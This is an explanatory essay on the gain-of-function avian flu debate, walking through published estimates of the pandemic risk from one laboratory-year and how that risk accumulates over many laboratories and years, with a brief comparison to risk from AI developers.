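# Laboratory-year pandemic risk estimates in the gain-of-function debate, and whether they can be a template for AI

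## What was the gain-of-function dispute about?

In policy debates, gain-of-function research means laboratory work that scientists expect to make a microbe more transmissible or more harmful in mammals. In late 2011, news of two such experiments on bird flu set off a dispute over whether such work was worth the risk of an accidental pandemic. Over the next few years, several critics estimated the probability that one laboratory would start a pandemic in one year, multiplied it by the number of laboratories and years, and judged the resulting risk far too high. Virologists who did this research thought the calculation was badly wrong, and one of them published a figure millions of times lower.

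### The ferret experiments

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that has killed huge numbers of poultry and occasionally infects people, usually those who handle birds. Between late 2003 and the spring of 2012, it infected at least 600 people and killed more than half of them, according to *After epic debate, avian flu research sees light of day* (Devitt, 2012), a University of Wisconsin–Madison news release. The true fatality rate may be lower, since mild cases tend to go unrecorded. The virus hardly ever passed from one person to another, which kept it from becoming a global emergency. Virologists disagreed about whether it could ever spread easily between people. Some suspected that any change that made it spread more easily would also make it less deadly.

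Two groups, led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, tested whether H5N1 could become able to spread among mammals. Both used ferrets, which respond to influenza much as humans do, and both produced a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and later told a reporter that the virus was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's a month later.

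No one yet knows how dangerous the two viruses would have been to people. Kawaoka's caused milder disease than the 2009 pandemic flu, and an existing vaccine and an antiviral drug both worked against it. None of the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air died, the virologist Angela Rasmussen pointed out in Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* (2024). Ferrets are also an imperfect guide, because some viruses that spread among them do not spread among people. These are good reasons to doubt the worst descriptions in the press, but they are weaker evidence that an accident would have been harmless. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who became the best-known critic of the work, told Drexler (2014), in *Q & A*, that an escaped strain could be disastrous with a death rate far below that of wild H5N1. The 1918 flu killed about 2% of the people it infected,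 or 50 to 100 million people.

### From misuse to accidents

The first dispute was over publication. In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government on research that others could misuse, recommended that the journals leave out details that would let someone repeat the work with bad intent. In March 2012 it changed its position, voting unanimously to publish a revised version of one paper and 12–6 to publish the other (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

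Some scientists thought the dispute should be about whether laboratories could contain the new viruses, not whether journals should publish the research, because other laboratories would work with the viruses either way. "This horse is out of the barn," the molecular biologist Richard Ebright told Butler, in *Fears Grow over Lab-Bred Avian Flu Virus* (2011). In the preceding decade, accidents at four high-containment laboratories in mainland China, Taiwan and Singapore had infected staff with SARS, the coronavirus that caused the 2003 epidemic. Michael Osterholm, a member of the advisory board, told Butler that SARS had only a limited ability to spread worldwide after such an accident, whereas an escaped flu would spread worldwide quickly.

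Laboratory accidents were also easier to quantify than deliberate release. Accidents leave records, but nobody knows how many people would like to start a pandemic, how capable they are, or how either will change. When Drexler asked Lipsitch why accidents were a bigger worry than malice, he said, "It's the one that I can quantify." That is a good reason to begin with accidents, but it doesn't show which danger is larger, and a calculation based only on accidents omits the risk of deliberate release.

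### The terms

The term "gain of function" is too broad to describe what worried people. Geneticists use it for any mutation that enhances a trait, and most such work is routine. Warmbrod, Montague and Gronvall (2021), in *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, observe that a broad reading would include the normal work of diagnostic laboratories. The critics objected to the particular function gained, which was the ability to spread between ferrets, and so perhaps between people. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) draw this distinction in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, where they call the technique itself common and important.

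They preferred the term "potential pandemic pathogens", which they defined as microbes that spread efficiently among people (or probably would), cause serious disease, meet little existing immunity, and differ genetically from the strains in circulation. The US health department later adopted a shorter definition, quoted in *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, that requires a pathogen to be likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and likely to cause significant illness or death. It leaves out immunity and genetic novelty. The definition determines which laboratories a risk calculation includes.

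Laboratories that handle microbes follow one of four biosafety levels (BSL). Level 1 is for low-risk organisms and needs no special equipment. At level 2, staff wear coats and eye protection and work behind lockable doors. Level 3 adds measures such as respirators and controlled airflow. Level 4, for agents such as Ebola, may require a full-body suit with its own air supply. Both ferret experiments took place at "BSL-3 enhanced", where staff shower and change clothes on the way out, the air pressure is lower inside than outside, and fine filters clean the exhaust air.

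Experts disagreed about whether that was enough. Peter Palese, a virologist in New York, told Butler that the existing rules were adequate, and a Japanese colleague, Masato Tashiro, warned that insisting on level 4 would shut out many of the researchers who could help prepare for a pandemic. The director of a French level 4 laboratory said the experiments should have been done at level 4. A Dutch commission confirmed that the enhanced level 3 conditions in Rotterdam were appropriate, while Canada's public health agency decided that an H5N1 virus able to spread efficiently between people required level 4. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka report both rulings in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* (2012).

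Select agents are a list of pathogens and toxins whose possession US law regulates. The rules apply only to agents on the list, but they cover all work with those agents, including low-risk experiments. The list matters for risk estimates because laboratories that hold select agents must report accidents, so their accident records are among the few that anyone can count. A US National Research Council report that Butler cites listed 395 biosafety breaches during work with select agents between 2003 and 2009, including seven laboratory-acquired infections.

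The gap between those two figures shows why the terms need to be kept separate. An incident is anything that goes wrong, and most incidents infect nobody. In 2013, for instance, a mouse carrying an altered SARS virus slipped out of a researcher's hands and ran under a freezer, where staff eventually caught it. A laboratory-acquired infection is one that a worker catches from material handled in the laboratory. An escape happens when the pathogen leaves the building, usually in a worker who goes home without knowing about the infection or without reporting it. Even then, an outbreak may stay small. Decroly, Berche and colleagues (2026) report in *Measures to strengthen international biosafety and biosecurity practices* that people handling monkeys in 1967 caught the then unknown Marburg virus, and that the outbreak ended after 31 infections and seven deaths. They add that the risk of transmission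 is much higher with respiratory viruses.

### Who wanted what

Lynn Klotz, a physical biochemist at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, was among the first to try to quantify the risk. Klotz had been on the Harvard faculty during the fights over recombinant DNA in the 1970s. After the Malta announcement, Klotz began searching the literature for laboratories that held SARS or especially dangerous flu strains, to estimate how soon a virus would escape from one of them. Klotz took the hardest line of the people who produced numbers, and came to oppose nearly all research that enhances potential pandemic pathogens.

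In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, voluntarily agreed to a 60-day pause, which eventually lasted a year. By October, Fouchier, Kawaoka and their colleague Adolfo García-Sastre were arguing that the work should restart wherever governments had decided on safety conditions. They said nobody could judge the threat from H5N1 in nature without more experiments of this type.

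The dispute intensified again in 2014, after federal laboratories in the United States mishandled live anthrax, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild bird flu sample with H5N1. None of these incidents involved enhanced viruses, but they happened in laboratories that should have been among the most careful in the country. That July, Lipsitch brought together 18 scientists, lawyers and ethicists in Cambridge, Massachusetts, as the Cambridge Working Group. One was Thomas Inglesby, the head of a health security centre, who later wrote the central risk estimate with Lipsitch. Four others had just finished terms on the government's advisory board, according to CIDRAP's *Experts call for risk-benefit talks on lab-modified pathogens* (2014).

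The Cambridge Working Group (2014) wanted the creation of potential pandemic pathogens curtailed until there had been a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks and benefits, along with a comparison against safer experiments. It proposed as a model the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists drew up rules for work with recombinant DNA. Some members already had a firm view of what the assessment would find. Two months earlier, Lipsitch and Galvani had called for an impartial study and, in the same summary, predicted that it would find the risks unjustifiable for influenza.

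The defenders replied within weeks under the name Scientists for Science. CIDRAP's *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens* (2014) reported that the 36 original signatories included Fouchier, Kawaoka and Palese. The group held that research on dangerous pathogens was essential, could be done safely and was already heavily regulated, and that the best protection lay in well-run, well-staffed laboratories rather than in limits on which experiments people may do. It also held that risk-benefit analyses are hard to get right because the results of research are often unexpected and build up over time. That is a fair point about benefits, but it does not prevent anyone from estimating the risk.

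The two camps were closer than their tone suggested, since both asked for a meeting and said they wanted proper risk assessment. But the defenders wanted assessments "based on specific experiments and existing laboratories", made by people with the right technical background, while the critics were willing to start from the accident record of high-containment laboratories in general. Much of the later disagreement over numbers comes from this difference. A laboratory with unusually good precautions will look far safer judged by its own equipment and procedures than by the average record of its class. The average may still be the better guide, though, if accidents tend to come from things a safety plan leaves out.

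The two sides also disagreed about the benefits. Kawaoka argued that once scientists know which genetic changes help the virus spread, people who monitor wild strains can look for those changes and prioritize vaccines against the worrying strains. Lipsitch replied that the same change can have different effects in different flu viruses. He also argued that governments do little with warnings, noting that most of China's live bird markets stayed open after H7N9, another bird flu, had begun killing people. Lipsitch and Galvani argued that the experiments should be compared with what the same money would achieve in safer research, which is a stricter test than whether the experiments do any good at all.

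### Why a probability needs a laboratory-year

Risk is usually calculated as the probability of an event multiplied by its consequence. Suppose, for illustration, that an activity has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 50 million people. Its expected deaths are 50, the same as for an activity that is certain to kill 50. A rare event can therefore carry more risk than a common one, which is why the critics were little reassured that laboratory escapes are rare. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, another critic, wrote in *The Irrationality of GOF Avian Influenza Virus Research* (2014) that the consequence of an accident could be anything from a handful of infections to a catastrophic pandemic. With a range that wide, the catastrophic pandemic accounts for nearly all of the expected deaths even if it is by far the least likely outcome.

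The probability that a laboratory starts a pandemic is meaningless without saying how much activity it covers. It could refer to one experiment, one building over its lifetime, or every laboratory on Earth this century, and the answers would differ enormously. Analysts therefore state the probability per unit of exposure. Nuclear engineers use the reactor-year. For pathogens the usual unit is the laboratory-year, which is one laboratory operating for one year. Ten laboratories operating for a decade make 100 laboratory-years.

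The laboratory-year lets an analyst divide the number of accidents at one set of laboratories by the years they operated, then apply that rate to a different set. It also treats every laboratory-year as alike, whether the laboratory has three staff or fifty and whether anyone there has ever worked with flu. Counting worker-years instead would account for size but not the other differences.

The dispute has drawn the interest of people concerned with AI because the people who create the risk are mostly not the people it would harm. A flu laboratory gets the discoveries and the grants, while the harm from an escape would fall on people everywhere, almost none of whom had any say in the experiment. Lipsitch complained to Drexler that research ethics has detailed rules for experiments on individual volunteers and nothing comparable for experiments that endanger the whole population. The companies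 developing advanced AI are in a similar position if, as many researchers fear, one of their systems could cause a catastrophe. *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* (The New Atlantis, 2025) notes that Asilomar has already inspired calls for caution in both fields. Each company may sincerely judge its own chance of disaster in a given year to be small, but everyone else is exposed to the risk from all of the companies, year after year. The laboratory-year was a way of adding up that kind of exposure.

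## How was the pandemic risk of one laboratory-year calculated?

In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. The pause affected 18 projects funded by the National Institutes of Health and was meant to give advisers time to work out how to assess the risks and benefits. That December, Lipsitch and Inglesby defended the pause in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014) and sketched a possible risk assessment for influenza. They called their calculation illustrative and asked others to challenge it.

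The calculation first multiplies the rate at which laboratory workers become infected by the spread probability, which is the chance that one such infection grows into a pandemic. The result, *p*, is the probability that one laboratory starts a pandemic in one year. Multiplying *p* by the number of people the pandemic would kill gives the expected deaths per laboratory-year.

### How often workers become infected

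The infection rate comes from the accident reports of US select agent laboratories. Henkel, Miller and Weyant of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reviewed the reports for 2004 to 2010 and found 11 laboratory-acquired infections, four of them in BSL-3 laboratories. *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (Fouchier, 2015) reports that an average of 292 laboratories a year had people with access to select agents, which comes to 2,044 laboratory-years over the seven years. The four BSL-3 infections therefore give a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory-year, or roughly one infection every 500 years for a single laboratory.

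Six of the 11 infections were with *Brucella* bacteria, four were with the bacterium that causes tularaemia, and one was with a soil fungus, according to CIDRAP's *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk* (2013). The 0.2% rate was therefore applied to a virus even though none of the infections behind it was viral, which was one of Fouchier's objections. Nobody died, and none of the workers infected anyone else, but this is little reassurance about flu because these diseases rarely pass between people.

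The division also understates the rate. The four infections all happened at BSL-3, but the 2,044 laboratory-years cover BSL-2, BSL-3 and BSL-4 together, because nobody has published separate figures. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed this out, and for this reason wrote that the rate was "at least" 0.2%. If half of the laboratory-years had been at BSL-3, for example, the rate would be 0.4%.

"At least" is slightly too strong, because four infections are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If infections occur independently and at a constant rate, four recorded infections are compatible (at the usual 95% level) with a true rate of about 0.05% to 0.5%, even before any correction to the denominator. The published calculation uses 0.2% as a fixed number, so its final range is narrower than the evidence justifies.

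Some infections are probably missing from the record too. Laboratories sent the CDC 16 incident reports in the first year and 269 in 2010, and the officials thought that outreach and clearer guidance explained most of the rise. If so, many incidents in the early years went unreported, though an illness is harder to overlook than a spill. In their January 2015 *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby added that many high-containment laboratories don't routinely test their workers' blood for signs of past infection. A worker who is infected but never feels ill may not appear in any count. Missing such infections matters more for flu than for most pathogens, because people without symptoms can pass it on.

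### Whether an infection would spread

An infected worker may infect nobody, or may infect two people who infect nobody else. Epidemiologists model this with a branching process, in which each case produces a random number of new cases. The average number, in a population with no immunity, is the basic reproduction number, R0. An outbreak can keep growing only if R0 is above 1, but even then it often dies out by chance while there are only a few cases.

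The chance that one case sets off a large outbreak depends heavily on how evenly people spread the virus. Suppose R0 is 1.5. If everyone is about equally infectious, so that the number each person infects varies only by chance, the probability is about 58%. If a small minority of people cause most of the infections, it can be below 10% at the same R0, because the first case usually infects nobody. It is therefore unsurprising that Lipsitch and Galvani got a range as wide as 5% to 60% from simple models of an accidental flu infection. Lipsitch and Inglesby used that range for their spread probability.

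They also cited a much more detailed simulation, *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013). It used census data to build a synthetic Dutch population, with people sorted into households, schools and workplaces. Each simulated outbreak began with one infected worker at a Rotterdam laboratory with 50 to 150 staff. About 30% of transmission happened at home, 18% at school, 19% at work and the rest in the wider community. Since no one can predict how transmissible a modified strain would be, Merler and colleagues tried R0 values from 1.1 to 2.5. Past flu pandemics have mostly had an R0 between 1.3 and 2.

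When officials did nothing, the virus caused an outbreak in about 25% of runs at an R0 of 1.1 and in more than 80% when R0 was above 2. In other runs, officials responded once someone had linked an illness to the laboratory. They closed the laboratory, quarantined its workers' households, traced contacts, and shut 90% of the schools within 30 kilometres for three weeks. In the standard version, tracers found 60% of infected close contacts, and the response started three days after the first warning. An outbreak counted as contained if it ended within five months with fewer than 1,000 cases.

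This worked well against a moderately transmissible virus. When R0 was below 1.5, fewer than 10% of escapes led to an uncontrolled outbreak, and the typical contained outbreak involved only three infections. It worked much less well against a virus like the 1918 virus, with an R0 of 1.8 or more.

Most of the failures at low R0 came from escapes that nobody noticed. No one detected the first worker's infection or any infections among colleagues and family, and the virus passed to strangers whom no one would connect with a laboratory. For viruses with an R0 above 1.5, this happened in up to 5% of escapes if the authorities could detect 60% of infected close contacts, and in up to 15% if they could detect only 40%. The 5% to 15% range, which appears in the paper's abstract, is closer to a minimum than to the whole probability of a pandemic for those viruses, since it leaves out the outbreaks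 that officials noticed and failed to stop.

Lipsitch and Inglesby summarized the simulation as a 10% to 20% risk that an infection would escape control and spread widely. Merler and colleagues gave no such single figure. The summary looks about right for a middling virus and a prompt response, but the results varied greatly with the assumptions. Rotterdam was probably the most favourable of the cities they tried. With R0 below 1.5, an outbreak was at least twice as likely in Paris as in Rotterdam. A laboratory in rural Wales was three to five times less likely to cause an outbreak than one in London. Merler and colleagues also left out drugs and vaccines. They doubted that an effective vaccine would exist for an engineered strain, and thought that giving antivirals only to patients and their close contacts would add little to quarantine and school closures.

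The simulation covers only a regional outbreak. To extend the estimate to a pandemic, Lipsitch and Inglesby relied on the historical record, in which nobody has ever stopped a readily transmissible flu from going global once it has become widespread. The spread probability has to come from models, because there is no accident record for a virus that researchers have selected for its ability to spread. A sceptic could cite the 109 infections that the CDC recorded among its own laboratory workers between 1947 and 1973, none of which led to a case among family or community members, but those infections involved a broad mix of microbes. The figure appears in the draft environmental study that followed the Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Intent* (2007) for a new animal disease laboratory.

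Multiplying the two numbers gives a low estimate of 0.01% (0.2% times 5%) and a high estimate of 0.12% (0.2% times 60%), which Lipsitch and Inglesby rounded to 0.1%. One laboratory working for one year on a transmissible flu virus would have between a one-in-10,000 and a one-in-1,000 chance of starting a pandemic.

### Counting workers instead of laboratories

Lipsitch and Inglesby repeated the calculation with data from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), a US government institute that runs its own laboratories. Between 1982 and 2003, its staff had three accidental infections in 634,500 hours of BSL-3 work. A full-time year is about 2,000 hours, so this is 317 worker-years and an infection rate of about 1% per worker per year. Multiplying that rate by the same 5% to 60% chance that an infection starts a pandemic gives a 0.05% to 0.6% chance of a pandemic for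 each full-time worker-year.

These numbers are per worker, and a laboratory usually has more than one, so the gap between them and the first set is larger than it looks. A laboratory with five people working full time at BSL-3 would have a 0.25% to 3% chance of starting a pandemic each year, at least 25 times the estimate from the select agent data.

At the NIAID rate, about 410 hours of BSL-3 work produce a 0.2% chance of infection. The two datasets would therefore agree if the average select agent laboratory did about eight hours of BSL-3 work a week, counting all its staff together. That is very little for a working laboratory, but some of the laboratories in the denominator weren't BSL-3, which lowers the average. Missed infections, different microbes and safety improvements since the 1980s could also account for some of the gap, though nobody has the data to say how much.

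Choosing a different unit can also make the same infections look trivial. The CDC officials divided all 11 by the number of people with permission to handle select agents, about 10,000 a year, and got 1.6 infections per 10,000 workers. They compared this with the rate of occupational illness in other scientific research, about 16 to 22 per 10,000, and concluded that the laboratories were doing well. That is a reasonable conclusion about the workers' own safety, but the rate doesn't measure how bad an infection would be for everyone else.

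Fouchier used the same denominator for the four BSL-3 infections and got about 0.006% per person per year. The NIAID figure is more than 160 times higher, though both are supposed to measure the risk to one worker in one year. The main problem with the denominator is that it counts everyone with permission to enter a laboratory, whether they are there every day or hardly ever. Lipsitch and Inglesby therefore argued for counting hours worked in BSL-3 instead.

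They were right to measure risk per year of work, because people catch infections from laboratory work while they are doing it. The NIAID data are weaker. They cover only three infections at one institute, and the time worked is an estimate. According to the Department of Homeland Security study, interviewers in a 2003 review asked senior scientists how many people had worked in their laboratories each day, over two decades, and what accidents they remembered. The reviewers checked the accidents against independent records. But if the scientists overestimated the working time by half, the true infection rate would be 50% higher than the calculated one. The study also reports that the reviewers called the institute's safety record "outstanding", despite an infection rate of 1% per worker-year, because no pathogen had escaped to infect a neighbouring community.

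### The death toll and its correction

Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's population, as earlier flu pandemics had, and put that population at 7 billion. The share of infected people who would die was much harder to guess. They used 60% as the worst case, close to the recorded death rate for H5N1 in people, and 1% for a greatly weakened version of the same virus.

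The low end is 24% of 7 billion people times 1%, or 17 million deaths. The high end is 38% of 7 billion times 60%, or 1.6 billion. Because of an arithmetic error, the article as first published gave "between 2 million and 1.4 billion". An erratum in February 2015 corrected the figures to 20 million and 1.6 billion, but copies with the old figures still circulate and later papers repeat them.

Correcting the slip changes only the upper end of the article's estimate of expected deaths per laboratory-year, from 1.4 million to 1.6 million. The lower end, 2,000, was already correct because it is 0.01% of 20 million, not of 2 million. The table shows both versions of the calculation with the corrected death toll.

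| | Select agent laboratories | NIAID laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Infections at BSL-3 | 4 | 3 |
| Exposure | 2,044 laboratory-years | 634,500 hours (317 worker-years) |
| Infection rate | 0.2% per laboratory-year | 1% per worker-year |
| Spread probability | 5% to 60% | 5% to 60% |
| Probability of a pandemic | 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year | 0.05% to 0.6% per worker-year |
| Deaths in a pandemic | 20 million to 1.6 billion | 20 million to 1.6 billion |
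| Expected deaths | 2,000 to 1.6 million per laboratory-year | 10,000 to about 10 million per worker-year |

The range for a laboratory-year is very wide, mostly because the death rate varies by a factor of 60. The spread probability varies by a factor of 12, and the share of people infected by less than two. The top figure also assumes that a single virus would spread very easily, infect as many people as the worst pandemics, and stay as deadly as H5N1 appears to be in people who catch it from birds. A less extreme case may be more useful. If the virus killed 2% of the people it infected, as the 1918 flu did, and infected 30% of the world, 42 million people would die. The expected deaths would then be 4,200 to 42,000 per laboratory-year.

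### Why the result could be too high or too low

Lipsitch and Inglesby listed several reasons why their numbers might overstate the risk. Most of this work takes place in enhanced BSL-3 laboratories, which may be safer than ordinary ones. Vaccines and antiviral drugs could protect the workers or make them less likely to pass the virus on. The virus might kill fewer than 1% of the people it infected, or spread among ferrets but not people. Scientists might also be able to engineer a strain that spreads less easily in humans but still works in animal experiments, a technique called molecular biocontainment.

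The possibility that the virus would not spread among people is the most important of these, because it could reduce the risk from a particular strain to almost nothing. But the researchers would not know that in advance, and nobody can test it directly. The allowance for vaccines and drugs should be small, because the 0.2% figure already reflects much of their effect. Lipsitch and Inglesby noted in their reply that many of the workers behind that figure had access to vaccines and prompt treatment, so the recorded infections are largely those that occurred despite these precautions. Reducing the rate again for the same precautions would count them twice.

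They give three reasons why the risk might be higher. The first is the mixed denominator. The second is that all the accident data come from the United States, but laboratories in many countries do these experiments, and some countries have looser standards. The third is that the calculation counts only deaths, leaving out people who would fall ill and recover, economic losses, interrupted schooling, and harm to the credibility of science.

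Some of these corrections are easy to estimate roughly. Restricting the denominator to BSL-3 might double or triple the infection rate. Better containment might cut it tenfold, as Fouchier proposed, though Lipsitch and Inglesby objected that this factor was arbitrary. Even at the low end of the range, a tenfold cut would leave 200 expected deaths per laboratory-year. Getting from there to a negligible risk would take several large, real reductions multiplied together.

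## How does the risk grow with the number of laboratories?

One infection every 500 years is the estimate for a single laboratory, but several laboratories were doing these flu experiments at once, and they expected to continue for years. Klotz argued in a statement to the National Institutes of Health, printed in its *Combined Public Comments*, that a small annual chance at each of many laboratories adds up to a large one. Lipsitch and Galvani thought that even a moderate-sized research programme would put many lives at risk.

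### The formula

Klotz's calculations are about escapes, so *p* here is the probability that a pathogen escapes from one laboratory in one year. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The consequences of a lab escape of a potential pandemic pathogen*, begin with the chance that nothing goes wrong. One laboratory gets through one year without an escape with probability 1 − *p*. If laboratory-years are independent of each other, two of them pass without an escape with probability (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*), and so on. *N* laboratories working for *Y* years make *N* × *Y* laboratory-years, so the chance of no escape at all is (1 − *p*)^(*N* × *Y*). In every other case there is at least one escape:

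Probability of at least one escape = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*N* × *Y*)

Laboratories and years are interchangeable in this formula. Ten laboratories over 30 years carry the same risk as 30 laboratories over ten.

When the risk is small, the product *p* × *N* × *Y* gives nearly the same answer as the formula. With a *p* of 0.02% and 100 laboratory-years, the product is 2% and the formula gives 1.98%. The gap widens as the product grows. The formula gives 18% when the product is 0.2, 63% when it is 1, 86% when it is 2, and 95% when it is 3. The product is the expected number of escapes, which can exceed 1, while the formula gives the probability of at least one escape, which can't. A decade with three escapes counts three times toward the expected number but only once toward the probability.

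Extra laboratories therefore still add risk as the chance of at least one escape levels off. Going from one expected escape to two raises that chance only from 63% to 86%, but it doubles the expected number of infected workers who go home.

The 63% came up in an exchange with Fouchier, who had expressed the risk at the Rotterdam laboratory as a waiting time. Fouchier wrote that at a *p* of one in a million, a worker would become infected about once in a million years. In 2015, Klotz called this simplistic in *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape* and asked what probability the million years stood for. The formula gives 63%, as it does for any small *p* when the number of laboratory-years is 1/*p*. Fouchier's method was sound, since 1/*p* is the average wait, but an average wait is easy to misread. A laboratory with an average wait of 500 years still has nearly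 a 10% chance of an escape in its first 50.

The formula assumes that every laboratory has the same *p*, but the result depends mostly on the average. If 30 laboratories each have a risk of 0.2% a year, the chance of at least one escape in ten years is about 45%. It is also about 45% if three of them have a risk of 2% a year and the rest have none. The riskiest laboratories largely determine the average. If 29 laboratories had Fouchier's one-in-a-million risk and the thirtieth had a risk of 0.2%, the chance of an escape in ten years would be 2%, nearly all of it from that one laboratory. If all 30 matched Fouchier's figure, the chance would be 0.03%.

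The same goes for the assumption that *p* stays constant over time. Variation in *p* causes little error if the average is right, but old accident records may be a poor guide to the future average, because laboratories may learn from their mistakes or less experienced groups may take up the work. The assumption that escapes are independent is more serious. If one fault, such as a defective batch of respirators, affects many laboratories, escapes will tend to cluster. For the same average rate, the chance of at least one escape is then lower than the formula implies, and the chance of several at once is higher.

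### Klotz's estimates

Klotz published escape estimates with this formula for several years. The table lists the main ones and adds the expected number of escapes. The published percentages all agree with the formula.

| Year | *p* | Laboratories | Years of work | Expected escapes | Chance of at least one escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0.3% | 42 | 12.8 | 1.6 | 80% |
| 2014 | 0.2% | 10 | 10 | 0.2 | 18% |
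| 2014, worst case | 2.4% | 10 | 10 | 2.4 | 91% |
| 2015 | 0.2% | 30 | 10 | 0.6 | 45% |
| 2015 | 0.02% | 30 | 10 | 0.06 | 5.8% |
| 2015 | 0.0001% | 30 | 10 | 0.0003 | 0.03% |
| 2019, select agent records | 0.25% to 0.34% | 14 | 5 | 0.17 to 0.24 | 16% to 21% |
| 2019, NIH records | 1.6% to 2.8% | 14 | 5 | 1.1 to 2.0 | 68% to 87% |

The 80% figure reached the public through HuffPost's *Managing Risks That Endanger Health*, which Klotz wrote with Sylvester, a science journalism professor. Undark reports another estimate from 2012, a 50% chance of an escape within five and a half years. With 42 laboratories and a *p* of 0.3%, the calculation gives exactly that result over the shorter period, so it is not a separate finding. Klotz now considers the 2012 results out of date.

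The 0.2% in the 2014 and 2015 estimates is the rate from the select agent accident record. For their worst case, Klotz and Sylvester took an official assessment that put the chance of a damaging release from a planned animal disease laboratory in Kansas at about 70% over 50 years, and solved the formula for the annual probability, which is 2.4%. For the 2015 letter, Klotz used in turn the 0.2%, a tenfold lower guess for a laboratory with rigorous precautions, and Fouchier's own figure.

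In *The Potential Pandemic Influenza Research Enterprise* (2019), Klotz searched two new sets of records for infections that nobody had detected or reported by the time the worker went home. Reports on select agent facilities for 2003 to 2017 contained ten clear cases and four possible ones in 4,067 facility-years, a rate of 0.25% to 0.34% per facility-year. Incident reports that Klotz obtained from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) contained 13 cases at a much smaller group of facilities, a rate five to ten times higher.

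Klotz couldn't explain the gap and based the main conclusions on the lower rate. That was sensible, because the NIH records have a selection problem. They include only the 58 facilities that had reported an incident, and many of the infections were a facility's first report. Klotz corrected for part of this by assuming that all 58 had operated since 2004, which lowered the rate from 2.8% to 1.6%, but that still leaves out facilities that had nothing to report. In addition, four of the 13 cases were latent tuberculosis infections, which aren't contagious.

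### From an escape to a pandemic

All of these percentages are for at least one escape, and most escapes would not start a pandemic. The infections behind the 0.2% count as escapes because the workers went home, but none of those workers infected anyone else. A hurried reader of the HuffPost article could easily mistake its 80% chance of an escape for the chance of a pandemic, because the article calls the risks of a man-made pandemic unacceptable almost immediately afterward. Klotz and Sylvester's 2014 article puts the spread probability at 1% to 30%. With that range, the 2012 inputs imply a 1.6% to 38% chance of a pandemic over the 12.8 years.

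Their best-known pandemic figure, 27% in ten years, multiplies the 91% chance of at least one escape by a 30% chance of spread. This shortcut works when escapes are rare, but here it understates the risk. The worst case has 2.4 expected escapes, so there would usually be more than one, and each could start a pandemic. The correct method first multiplies *p* by the spread probability, which gives a 0.72% chance that a given laboratory starts a pandemic in a given year. Applying the formula to that figure gives a 51% chance of a pandemic in ten years.

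Counting more laboratories raises the worst-case estimate without making it more likely to be true. The worst case uses the highest value of both inputs, and the higher *p* came from an assessment of foot-and-mouth virus, a livestock disease. With a *p* of 0.2% and a spread probability of 1%, the same ten laboratories would have a 0.2% chance of starting a pandemic in ten years. Klotz and Sylvester led with the 27% figure and described their worst case as "not improbable", but gave no overall figure for the low end.

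The 2019 paper makes a more restrained estimate. It multiplies 15%, a mid-range probability of spread, by the 15.84% chance of an escape in five years. The paper prints the result as 2.5%, although the product is 2.4%, and Undark later quoted Klotz's figure as 2.37%. Allowing for more than one escape raises the probability to 2.55%, which happens to be closer to the misprinted figure than to the correct product.

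### Which laboratories count

Nobody keeps a list of the laboratories that work with potential pandemic pathogens, so *N* is itself an estimate. Klotz used at least five different values. The 2012 figure of 42 came from a literature search that Klotz began after the Malta announcement. The 2014 figure of ten was an assumption based on letters to *Science* and *Nature* in which 22 virologists announced their interest in making H7N9 transmissible between mammals. In 2015, Klotz doubled the 15 laboratories subject to the US funding pause to allow for those elsewhere that had no NIH money. In 2016, Klotz wrote in *A Role for the BWC in Oversight of Lab-created Potential Pandemic Pathogens* that perhaps more than 35 laboratories were creating or studying such pathogens.

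The assumed number of laboratories makes a considerable difference. With a *p* of 0.2%, the chance of at least one escape in ten years is 18% for ten laboratories, 24% for 14, 45% for 30 and 57% for 42. The estimate varies much more with *p*. In the 2015 letter, changing *p* alone moves it from 45% to 0.03%.

The count of 14 is the best documented. In *Minimum Estimate of Number of Labs Influenza PPP Research Enterprise*, Klotz (2019) searched the biomedical database PubMed for work published between 2012 and November 2018, and found 17 relevant papers from 14 facilities. Klotz left out earlier work because the aim was to estimate the risk from current and future research. The search covered H5N1 and H7N9 strains that could spread between mammals through the air or by contact, similar strains of other bird flu viruses that had infected people, and human viruses from past pandemics to which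 few people are now immune. The paper's abstract describes all 14 facilities as having created airborne bird flu viruses, a narrower category than the search covered.

Klotz regarded 14 laboratories as a minimum. The search would miss unpublished work and some papers in languages other than English, which mattered because much of the recent research seemed to be taking place in Asia. Klotz didn't think it worth spending more weeks looking, since the risk from 14 was already intolerable.

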